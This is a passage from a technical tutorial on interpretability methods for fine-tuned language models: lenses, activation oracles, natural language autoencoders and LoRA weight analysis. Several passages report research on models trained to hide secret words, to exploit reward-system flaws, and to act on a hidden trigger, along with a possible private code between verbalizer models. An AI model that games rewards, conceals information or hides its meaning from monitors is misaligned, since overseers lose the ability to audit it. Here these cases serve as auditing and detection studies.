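Conversely, a word can appear for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the text. Telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept's name appear more often than giving no instruction. In a chat model, words for the assistant's reaction, such as concern about safety, can appear while the model is still reading the user's message. If "doctor" appears at the word "discharge" in a clinical chat model, it might therefore be part of the advice the model is about to give.

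The J-lens covers only part of the hidden state. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the roughly 25 J-lens vectors active at once accounted for at most 10% of the variance of the hidden states. As *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes, a lens can also identify a variable in the model without showing how the model computes it.

### A lens from the base model or the fine-tuned model

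A J-lens describes the layers between the hidden state and the output. In the hospital model, the adapters changed layers 21 to 32, so a layer 20 lens fitted on the base model no longer describes those layers exactly. One can still apply that lens to both models to compare them on the same basis, or fit a new lens on the fine-tuned model.

Let h and J be the base model's hidden state and lens matrix, and h′ and J′ those of the fine-tuned model. If W_U is the same in both, and leaving normalisation aside, the total change in the scores is

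W_U J′h′ − W_U Jh = W_U J(h′ − h) + W_U (J′ − J)h′

The first term on the right is the change in the hidden state, measured with the base lens. The second is the change in how later layers process it. Using the base lens for both models isolates the first term, while using each model's own lens combines the two.

For "The patient is ready for discharge", the four combinations of hidden state and lens at layer 20 might look like this.

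| Hidden state from | Lens from | Highest-ranked words | Score of "summary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | home, hospital, release, leave | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuned model | Base model | home, hospital, release, patient | 1.2 |
| Base model | Fine-tuned model | summary, home, medications, hospital | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model | summary, home, medications, hospital | 3.2 |

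Giving each model its own lens can make a change in the later layers look like a change in the representation of "discharge". With separate lenses, the score for "summary" rises from 1.0 to 3.2, but only 0.2 of that rise comes from the change in the hidden state, as measured with the base lens. The other 2.0 comes from the later layers, which now turn nearly the same hidden state into "summary". The third row confirms this, since the refitted lens also puts "summary" first for the base model's hidden state.

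The base lens can mislead in the opposite way, as a base model's concept direction can. If fine-tuning moves the hospital sense to a new direction at layer 20 and trains the later layers to use that direction, the base lens may show weak or unrelated words, and only the refitted lens will show the sense.

Published work differs on whether to decode a fine-tuned model's hidden states with the base model's lens or with one fitted to the fine-tuned model. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who use lenses to read differences between two models, always decode with the base model's lens and unembedding matrix. They consider this conservative because the decoder can't introduce a signal of its own, and it lets them use one lens for every fine-tune of the same base model. Ni and Zou studied what an instruction-tuned Gemma model represented. Its public lens came from the base model, so they fitted a new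 one on the instruction-tuned model with 100 Wikipedia sequences and kept the base lens as a secondary readout. The *Jacobian Lens Playground*, an online tool for inspecting chat models, hides lenses that exist only for a base model, because switching to the instruction-tuned version "would invalidate the fitted lens". This rule is sensible for a tool meant to show what a chat model is likely to output, but too strict for measuring how far a hidden state has moved.

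A refitted lens should be fitted on the same texts as the base lens, with the same prompt format and number of positions. If one lens is fitted on Wikipedia and the other on clinical notes, the second term above includes the difference between the texts. Fitting the base lens twice, on separate halves of the texts, shows how much J varies by chance. A J++ lens uses only questions the model answers correctly, and fine-tuning may change which ones those are. Restricting both fits to questions that both models answer correctly keeps the questions the same.

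We can check whether refitting is likely to matter without computing the full Jacobian, by multiplying its transpose by a few random vectors. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a public dataset, uses 32 fixed random vectors to follow the Jacobian at layer 20 through 24 training checkpoints, and stores full matrices only for the final model. Each product takes one backward pass per prompt, so 32 vectors take 1/128 as much compute as the full matrix in a model of width 4,096. If the products for the base and fine-tuned models are about as similar as those from two halves of the texts, the two lenses will probably give similar readouts for most hidden states. But random vectors can miss a change confined to a few directions, and low-rank adapters may well produce one. Adding the unembedding rows of "home", "summary" and "voltage" to the random vectors tests the directions that matter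 for "discharge" and takes three more backward passes per prompt.

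## Having a language model describe a hidden state

A verbalizer is a language model that receives a hidden state as part of its input and writes about it in ordinary sentences. It could describe a hidden state as "a patient waiting to go home", which the lenses in the previous section can't do because they return single tokens. However, a language model can write a plausible sentence about almost any input, including a vector it can't interpret.

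### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced the simplest version, Patchscopes, in 2024. As described in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026), the target model reads a text, and the researcher saves its hidden state at one token. A second model then reads a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is", while the researcher replaces the hidden state at one position with the saved one. The second model then completes the sentence. If the two models are copies of each other, the second needs no training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same technique to have a model repeat a word from the hidden state at the word's last token.

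Results depend heavily on which layer receives the saved state. Researchers often try every layer and count a success if any output contains the correct answer, which gives a 32-layer model 32 attempts. Li and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on facts such as an athlete's sport. For that fact, accuracy averaged 73% across 15 source layers under this rule, but was 16% when they inserted a hidden state from layer 15 into a single layer.

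### Activation oracles

Training the second model makes it more reliable. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer questions about hidden states, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to a much wider range of tasks. Their oracle is a copy of the target model with its own LoRA adapter. Its prompt contains the number of the source layer, one placeholder token for each hidden state, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, its own hidden state h at each placeholder becomes

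h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the hidden state from the target model. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), then h has length 5, v points along the second coordinate, and the result is (3, 9). A v of (0, 200) gives the same result. This norm matching keeps the input in a range the oracle can handle, whatever layer v came from. It also means that an oracle can't detect a fine-tune that only lengthened the hidden states.

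Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, such as what tone it prescribed for the assistant. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose hidden states it received. For Qwen3-8B, training took 10 hours on one H100 GPU. All the hidden states came from the base model.

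They then applied the oracles to fine-tuned models. In the Taboo test, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT had each learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle received hidden states from prompts that did not contain the word, and named it in 21% of cases. The best earlier interpretability method, based on the logit lens, named it in 4%. On another test, in which Llama-3.3-70B followed concealed instructions, the oracle's lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%.

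*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) repeated the secret-word test with four oracles and 6,000 samples for each. It compared free answers with a forced choice, in which the oracle scores each of the 20 possible words and the highest-scoring word counts as its answer.

| Target model | Free answer correct | Forced choice correct |
|---|---|---|
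| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% |

The first figure is close to the original 21%. Almost all the wrong free answers contained none of the 20 words. The oracle usually wrote something generic, such as "secret" or "password", even when it gave the right word the highest score among the candidates. Free answers therefore understate what an oracle can extract. The two senses of "discharge" are known in advance, so scoring both is better than asking an open question.

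Here too, accuracy depends on which layer the hidden state comes from. In Qwen3.6-27B, Torrielli and colleagues found 6% accuracy for states taken halfway through the model and 41% for states taken three-quarters of the way through.

### Natural language autoencoders

Much of an oracle's training requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. The verbalizer turns a hidden state h, rescaled to length 1, into a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only that text and produces a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of

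‖h − ĥ‖²

so a description counts as good if the reconstructor can recover the hidden state from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through sampled words. It writes several descriptions of each hidden state, and training favours the ones with the smallest error.

Starting both models as plain copies of the target produced nonsensical descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and write down what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each. They first trained both models on these summaries. They acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases and still influence the style of the finished descriptions.

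They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean hidden state. The fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30% of what one would get by always guessing the mean.

A high fraction of variance explained doesn't guarantee that the descriptions cover a particular property. If the difference between the senses of "discharge" accounted for 1% of the variance, leaving it out of every description would lower the fraction by at most 0.01. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found signs of this in Qwen3-8B. After early training, descriptions became less useful for dating a book excerpt, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that descriptions may lose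 details that contribute little to reconstruction and gain ones that contribute more.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether descriptions relate to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of the hidden state at the line break mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited the related words, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the hidden state. The steered model ended the line in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description had evidently captured something the model used, though some of the new lines were garbled.

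### Whether the description reflects only the text

Li and colleagues raised the main objection in a paper first released in September 2025. A hidden state contains a good deal of the text that produced it, so a verbalizer could recover that text and answer from its own knowledge, as any language model could after reading the text. The description would then give no privileged information, meaning information available only from inside the target model.

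The same model, given the question and the original text but no hidden states, did at least as well as the verbalizers on six kinds of facts, such as a country's currency.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer, using Pan and colleagues' method | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's hidden states. An ordinary Llama model that saw only these imperfect reconstructions also averaged 0.64. Verbalizers could therefore get the same score by recovering the text, though this doesn't prove that they work that way.

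In a further experiment, they fine-tuned Llama on invented biographies and asked verbalizers about the people in them. When the biographies followed stereotypes linking names to countries, the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. After they shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time. Its answers then fitted the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned.

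Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, with even more worrying results. They trained the verbalizer on facts about invented people who were absent from the target model's training data. The target's hidden states couldn't contain these facts, so any correct answer had to come from the verbalizer. It still answered correctly 12–45% of the time, depending on the question, though lucky guesses may explain part of this because each question had at most ten possible answers.

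If a verbalizer mentions leaving hospital when it describes a hidden state from "The patient is ready for discharge", we learn almost nothing about that hidden state, because anyone who reads the sentence can give the same answer.

### Secrets that exist only in the fine-tuned weights

The best reply is to test verbalizers on facts that neither the text nor the verbalizer contains. In the secret-word test, the word exists only in the weights of the fine-tuned model. The oracle learned from the base model, and without hidden states its input is the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. With hidden states, all four of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles did far better. At least in this setting, verbalizers can report something that the text doesn't reveal.

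It is less clear how well this carries over to a domain term. Training a Taboo model makes one word relevant to almost everything it writes, which probably leaves a much stronger signal than a shift in the sense of "discharge". Karvonen and colleagues say that their fine-tunes are narrower than realistic ones.

Their own version of the biography test gave weaker results. When the text contained only a person's name, oracles for the open models named attributes such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned open models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, so the oracles missed most of what the models could state. Karvonen and colleagues note that the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions, and suspect that the hidden states may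 not encode the facts robustly. An oracle's failure to mention a fact is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't learned it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried their autoencoder (NLA) on a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned about flaws in reward systems from documents describing a fictional research paper, and had then been trained to exploit most of those flaws. Auditing agents with access to the NLA could discover this without seeing any of the training data. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, so it may already have contained information about the fictional paper. That would help an auditor, who can use information from any source, but it would make it harder to tell what a particular hidden state contains.

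A verbalizer can also be useful when the text does contain the answer. Bazzani, then an Anthropic fellow, and Mossing, of Anthropic, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own hidden states than when it read the text. Its hidden states evidently encoded clues that it didn't use when asked directly. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a capable enough model could get the information from the text.

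Tests on predicting behaviour have been less favourable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) let an agent query oracles, sparse autoencoders or NLAs up to five times before predicting how a model would behave. Bazzani and Mossing report that, in this test, several such tools, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

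In one experiment in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained a model on an oracle's tasks but gave it the text instead of the hidden states. It performed similarly to the oracle, though they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. They add that an oracle would still be useful if text alone worked equally well, because it can show whether a specific hidden state contains the information. That is the question for the hospital model, since the text is the same for both models and only the hidden states differ.

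### Confabulation

Verbalizers often add false details, which researchers call confabulation. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description got the subject right but named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. In their tests on Opus 4.6, claims about a text's theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations.

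*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is an outside evaluation of the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims, compared them with the text, and judged 76–93% of them to be unsupported or contradicted. The descriptions were still very informative, since a judge that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

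A statement about what the model predicts next may be accurate even if the text doesn't support it, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of each description is wrong about the model. But many errors were inventions. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three different names, all wrong.

It is unclear whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that confabulation and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. All three changed steadily over training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that better reconstruction requires more confabulation.

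The training objective helps explain why false details remain. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify a hidden state while describing it wrongly. Experiments in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) support this. Descriptions identified the right hidden state from 40 candidates 95% of the time. Making one claim false barely changed this rate and increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true hidden state by only 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees when using the description of another hidden state.

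A false claim barely changes the reconstruction error because it moves the reconstruction almost at right angles to the existing error. If that error has length 1 and the move has length 0.1, the new error is √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005. Reconstruction error can therefore show that a description belongs to a different text, but it can rarely show that one of its claims is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average and with a lot of noise.

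The objective can also fail to reward true statements. Suppose a hidden state of length 1 is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Ruling out up and down is informative, but the average of right and left is still zero. As Lek and colleagues show, the smallest achievable error depends only on the length of the average μ of the hidden states that fit the description:

smallest average error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

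It is 2 both with and without the extra information. Flow-NLA instead trains the reconstructor to model the whole range of hidden states that fit a description. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this slowed the growth of confabulation and kept most of the gain in usefulness.

The two models could also develop a private code, using words that help the reconstructor but mean something else to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of this, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduced the explained variance only slightly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes the stricter check of scoring the description with a reconstructor that was not trained alongside the verbalizer. Wording that helps only the original reconstructor is probably part of a private code.

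### How to use a verbalizer on a domain term

Repeating the question is a simple way to filter out confabulation. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and kept a case only if at least 80% of the answers agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Torrielli and colleagues found that asking the oracle how confident it was gave useless answers on all four models, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time.

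Checking for agreement across samples reduces random errors but not bias from the verbalizer's own training, which matters for domain terms. If the verbalizer defaults to reading "discharge" as leaving hospital, all 20 samples will repeat that reading.

Comparing neighbouring tokens also helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. Bauer and colleagues found fewer confabulations from oracles when they supplied hidden states from more positions. But adding positions makes it harder to tell which token carries the information, and a position after "discharge" may contain a clue from later in the sentence.

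The phrasing of a question can also change the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw scores shift by up to 10% after simple rewordings. Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" to everything. On a test for flattery, one oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, but the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.83. When comparing models, it is better to use these scores than to count the answers.

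The most important control is to use the same verbalizer and question on the base model's hidden state for the same text. An oracle trained on the base model is a good choice because it can't have learned the hospital's notes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs also transfer well between fine-tunes, though the researchers didn't study this carefully. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracles the difference between two models' hidden states directly.

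The comparison is most informative when the word's meaning is ambiguous in the sentence. For example, the oracle could score "leaving hospital" and "releasing electrical charge" as answers for "discharge" in "The discharge took hours".

| What the oracle receives | Probability of "leaving hospital" |
|---|---|
| The text, with no hidden state | 60% |
| Hidden state from the base model | 62% |
| Hidden state from the fine-tuned model | 91% |

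The text is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the increase from 62% to 91%. The oracle's knowledge is also the same, although it may affect how the oracle interprets an unfamiliar vector. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning moved the hidden state towards something the oracle associates with hospitals. With "The patient is ready for discharge", all three rows might be 99%, and comparing them wouldn't show whether fine-tuning had any effect.

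The increase might not be specific to "discharge". If the oracle also becomes more likely to place "The meeting took hours" in a hospital, the fine-tune has probably made hidden states look more medical in general. Asking the oracle the same question about several ordinary words tests for this.

An NLA can suggest changes that nobody thought to ask about, but it takes much more compute than scoring two fixed answers. Ten 500-token descriptions for each of 400 sentences in two models come to 4 million generated tokens, and scoring the answers takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to generate them. A reasonable compromise is to read NLA descriptions for a few dozen sentences, note any theme that appears in the fine-tuned model's descriptions but not in the base model's, and test that theme on new sentences with an oracle or a probe.

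## How a low-rank update changes a hidden state

The oracle example in the previous section suggested that fine-tuning had moved the hidden state at "discharge". With LoRA, we can look for the cause in the weight change (α/r)BA. We can easily compute what this product does to a single input, but following its effect through the rest of the model is much harder.

### Read directions and write directions

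An adapted matrix receives a vector x and returns W₀x + (α/r)BAx. Let a₁ to aᵣ be the rows of A and b₁ to bᵣ the columns of B. Multiplying x by A gives r dot products, and multiplying the result by B adds up the columns of B in those proportions:

(α/r)BAx = (α/r)[(a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂ + … + (aᵣ·x)bᵣ]

The adapter measures the input along each row aᵢ, called a read direction, and changes the output along each column bᵢ, called a write direction.

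Suppose a rank-1 adapter has read direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), write direction (0, 0, 1) and a scale α/r of 2. The input (1, 1, 0) has a dot product of 1.4 with the read direction, so the adapter adds 2.8 along the third axis. For the input (1, −1, 0), the dot product is 0.2 and the adapter adds 0.4. It adds nothing for (0.6, −0.8, 0), which is perpendicular to the read direction.

Only some of these directions lie in hidden-state space. In the hospital model, the query, key, value, gate and up matrices take the normalised hidden state as input, so their read directions can be compared with a concept direction (in Llama models, after accounting for the learned scale that normalisation applies to each coordinate). Only the attention output matrix and the MLP down matrix write to the residual stream, so only their write directions can be compared with a concept direction. A write direction of the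 gate matrix, for example, has 16,384 coordinates, one for each internal unit of the MLP, while a concept direction has 4,096.

The way training builds the two sets of directions affects how easy they are to interpret. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive the gradients. For one position with input x, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Then

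∂L/∂B = (α/r) g(Ax)ᵀ

∂L/∂A = (α/r) Bᵀg xᵀ

Since B starts at zero, the gradient of A is zero at the first step and only B changes. With plain gradient descent, the write directions start out as combinations of the output changes that would reduce the loss, while the read directions are still random. Later steps add multiples of the training inputs to the rows of A, so a trained read direction is a mixture of its random starting values and those inputs. The random part still influences the output, but it contains no information about the hospital's notes.

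### Why the individual components are not unique

It is tempting to interpret the columns of B one at a time, but for ranks above 1 they have no fixed meaning. For any invertible r by r matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

so the adapter with factors BR and R⁻¹A changes the model in exactly the same way. For example, one rank-2 adapter might have read directions a₁ and a₂ and write directions b₁ and b₂. Another might have read directions a₁ − a₂ and a₂ and write directions b₁ and b₁ + b₂. If an input has dot products of 3 with a₁ and 1 with a₂, the first adapter adds 3b₁ + b₂. The second adds (3 − 1)b₁ + 1(b₁ + b₂), which is the same vector. If a₁ tracked mentions of patients and a₂ mentions of medication, someone studying the second adapter might conclude that it had learned to contrast the two.

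The singular value decomposition avoids this problem because it depends only on the product:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The v vectors are the new read directions and the u vectors are the new write directions. All have length 1, and the vectors in each set are perpendicular to one another. Each singular value σ measures the strength of one v and u pair, and the pairs are ordered from strongest to weakest. The decomposition is unique apart from signs, unless two singular values are equal. When two are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate their vectors by a large angle, so it is safer to interpret the plane spanned by the two v vectors, or by the two u vectors, than the individual vectors.

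The decomposition takes little computation even for large matrices. B and Aᵀ can each be written as a matrix with perpendicular unit columns times an r by r matrix, so for a rank-16 adapter, the only matrix left to decompose is 16 by 16.

Component i contributes (α/r)σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ, so a large singular value σᵢ doesn't guarantee a large effect on the text of interest. Before scaling by α/r, a component with σ = 5 adds a vector of length 0.5 if vᵢ·x is 0.1, while one with σ = 1 adds a vector of length 3 if vᵢ·x is 3. Finding which components act on "discharge" therefore requires measuring σᵢ(vᵢ·x) at that word across the sampled sentences. One component may also mix several concepts, because singular vectors have to be perpendicular and the directions that represent concepts don't.

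### From one adapter to a later layer

Another common error is to treat the activation difference at layer 20, the fine-tuned model's hidden state minus the base model's, as the output of an adapter. By layer 20, earlier adapters have already changed the input. If a matrix receives x in the base model and x′ in the fine-tuned model for the same text, its output changes by

W₀x′ + (α/r)BAx′ − W₀x = W₀(x′ − x) + (α/r)BAx′

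The first term on the right is the frozen matrix's response to earlier changes, and it can be large even where the matrix has no adapter. The second term is the contribution of the matrix's own adapter.

Normalisation spreads an adapter's change to coordinates that the adapter didn't modify. Suppose a hidden state is (3, 4, 0) and an adapter adds 12 along the third axis. Normalising to length 1 gives (0.60, 0.80, 0) in the base model and about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92) in the fine-tuned one, so the first two coordinates shrink by more than half.

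A gated MLP can turn one write direction into several. In the rank-1 example above, suppose the two inputs are also the hidden states at that point, so the adapter changes them to (1, 1, 2.8) and (1, −1, 0.4). Suppose the next MLP multiplies the second coordinate by the third and adds the result to the first. Without the adapter, the third coordinate is zero, so the MLP adds nothing. With it, the MLP adds 2.8 for the first input and −0.4 for the second. The activation differences are then (2.8, 0, 2.8) and (−0.4, 0, 0.4), which are perpendicular, so the differences produced by a rank-1 update span two dimensions after one more layer.

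Attention also brings changes from other positions into a token's hidden state. The change at "discharge" may come largely from adapters that acted on "patient" several words earlier, rather than from what the adapters do at "discharge" itself.

The hospital model's activation differences can therefore span more than 16 dimensions, even though its adapters have rank 16. By layer 20, the adapters on the output and down matrices alone can write along 20 × 2 × 16 = 640 directions, and the frozen weights can spread the changes further. The simple formula gives the exact difference only in special cases, such as when the only adapter is on one down matrix, the hidden state is read right after that layer, and the MLP's output isn't normalised further.

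Switching off one layer's adapters at a time shows how much the difference at layer 20 depends on each layer. These effects generally won't add up to the total, because the output of later adapters depends on the changes made by earlier ones.

### Rank-1 adapters as measuring instruments

At rank 1, R is a single number, so the read and write directions are fixed apart from length and sign. Each adapted matrix gives one dot product a·x to record per token. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used this in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* to study what a model learns when trained to reason at length. They trained rank-1 adapters on all seven matrices in every layer of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many weights as the base model.

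| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (maths) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The model has 448 adapted matrices, so the adapters produce 448 numbers per token. For each number, a language model described what the 64 contexts with the strongest activations had in common. It classified 22% of the adapter directions as having a single clear meaning, roughly the same share as for ordinary MLP neurons. One direction activated on the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step, and another on the numbers that mark positions in a molecule's name.

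Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together. The share of features with a clear meaning rose to 62%, which suggests that even rank-1 adapters encode many concepts as combinations of directions, and that most single directions don't correspond to a single concept.

Removing all the attention adapters lowered benchmark performance but left it above the base model's. Removing all the MLP adapters lowered it much more, to below the base model's on one of the three benchmarks. However, Ward and colleagues got inconclusive results when they tried to steer the model by adding the learned directions. They needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see any effect, and at that strength the model tended to write "Wait" and similar words. The descriptions therefore indicate when an adapter direction is active, but they are weak evidence of what it does.

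A rank-1 version of the hospital fine-tune would give 7 × 32 = 224 numbers at "discharge", one for each adapted matrix. Comparing these numbers between hospital and electrical sentences would show which read directions respond to the sense of the word. The hospital uses the rank-16 model, so any finding from the rank-1 version would still need to be checked there.

### Adapters that add nearly the same vector everywhere

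Some adapters are even simpler than their rank suggests. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tunes with surprisingly broad effects. One taught Gemma 3 12B to choose the risky option in a range of scenarios, without labelling any option as risky. The model could then describe itself as risk-seeking. Other fine-tunes taught it distances from an unnamed city, which it could then identify, or inputs and outputs of an unnamed function.

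Adapting a single down matrix often worked at least as well as adapting the MLPs in every layer. For each task, Wang and colleagues took the adapter from the best layer and recorded the vector it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. The cosine similarities between these vectors were almost always close to 1 or −1, so each adapter added vectors along essentially one direction, despite having rank 64.

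LoRA has no constant term, but it can still produce a nearly constant vector. If x̄ is the average input, then

BAx = BAx̄ + BA(x − x̄)

and the first part is the same for every token. If v₁·x̄ is 5 and the inputs differ from the average by at most 0.5 along v₁, the amount written along u₁ varies by no more than 10%.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so the similarities alone don't show that the adapter adds a constant amount. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the added vectors into one fixed vector and used it in place of the adapter. On the function task, the fixed vector also produced the broad effect, but less reliably. Training a fixed vector from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on every task except one with a hidden trigger, where both methods generalised poorly.

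Applying the logit lens to the vector for safe choices gave words such as "cautious" and "lowering", but also the unrelated word "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo gave nothing recognisable. Vectors trained for the same function from different random seeds had low cosine similarity to one another, so many different vectors can evidently produce the same behaviour. Two fine-tunes that write along different directions may therefore have learned the same thing.

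In the running example, fine-tuning raised the projection at "discharge" by 1.5 in both the hospital sentence and the electrical one. Adding a constant vector would explain this, but that vector could still have an effect specific to one sense. In the hidden-trigger task, for example, Wang and colleagues trained one fixed vector, always added at the last token, that made the model choose risky options only when the trigger was present, at least on prompts like those in training.

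They suggest that the vector works by changing the query. If v is the vector that reaches the query matrix W_Q, and k is the key at another position, the attention score becomes

W_Q(x + v)·k = W_Qx·k + W_Qv·k

The second term depends on k, so the same v can increase attention to one earlier word but not to another. Suppose a head divides its weight equally between "patient" and one other position, and v raises the score for "patient" by 2. The weight on "patient" rises from 50% to 88%. If the sentence had "capacitor" instead, the score might not change, and the weights would stay equal. The trigger stopped working when Wang and colleagues restored the base model's queries at the last token in every layer. This supports the account, although they call the evidence preliminary.

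Each of these fine-tuned models learned one narrow behaviour. A model trained on a large set of hospital notes learns vocabulary, abbreviations, formatting and facts, so there is less reason to expect a single vector. Computing the cosine similarities for each adapter on ordinary and clinical text would test this and takes little compute.

### Intruder dimensions

So far the singular vectors have been those of the update BA. Shuttleworth and colleagues instead compared the singular vectors of the whole matrix before and after fine-tuning. They call a singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it is nearly perpendicular to every singular vector xᵢ of the original:

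maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε

where ε is a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. Their own definition omits the absolute value, but the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and *Beyond LoRA* (2026) includes it. The original singular vectors span the whole space, so it may seem impossible for a vector to be nearly perpendicular to all of them. In 4,096 dimensions, however, a vector divided evenly among them has a cosine similarity of only 1/√4,096 = 0.016 with each.

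An intruder dimension is therefore a direction that the base model could already represent. Fine-tuning makes it a singular vector of the weight matrix, usually one with a large singular value.

In Llama 2 7B models fine-tuned on maths or code, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors of LoRA matrices at ranks up to 256. They found none at rank 2,048 in the model trained on maths, and almost none after full fine-tuning. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, as did keeping α fixed at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank.

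Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict when an intruder appears. For a square matrix with p singular values σᵢ, the critical strength is

θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀), where φ(z) = average of z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z₀ is slightly larger than the largest singular value. The theory predicts an intruder when the largest singular value of the scaled update (α/r)BA exceeds θ̄, assuming that the update's directions are unrelated to those of the original matrix. Suppose the largest of 4,096 singular values is 10 and z₀ is 10.1. If the others are close to zero, θ̄ is about 10. If they are all 8, it is about 3.7, so a much weaker update can create an intruder.

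Across 18 adapters, the prediction fell within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of matrices. Using each adapter's median threshold as the guess for all its matrices did equally well, but that requires measuring the thresholds first and doesn't identify which matrices are most at risk. Real intruders tended to appear at somewhat weaker updates than predicted.

The theory also explains why full fine-tuning rarely creates intruders. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 350 to 390 directions, so even the strongest direction was typically below 1% of the critical strength, whereas LoRA has to concentrate its update in at most r directions. How often intruders appear also depends on the base model. At rank 256, with the same training recipe, 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B had intruders, compared with none in OLMo-2-7B.

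Intruders matter mainly because of forgetting, the loss of abilities unrelated to the fine-tuning task. Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to a fraction λ of its size:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

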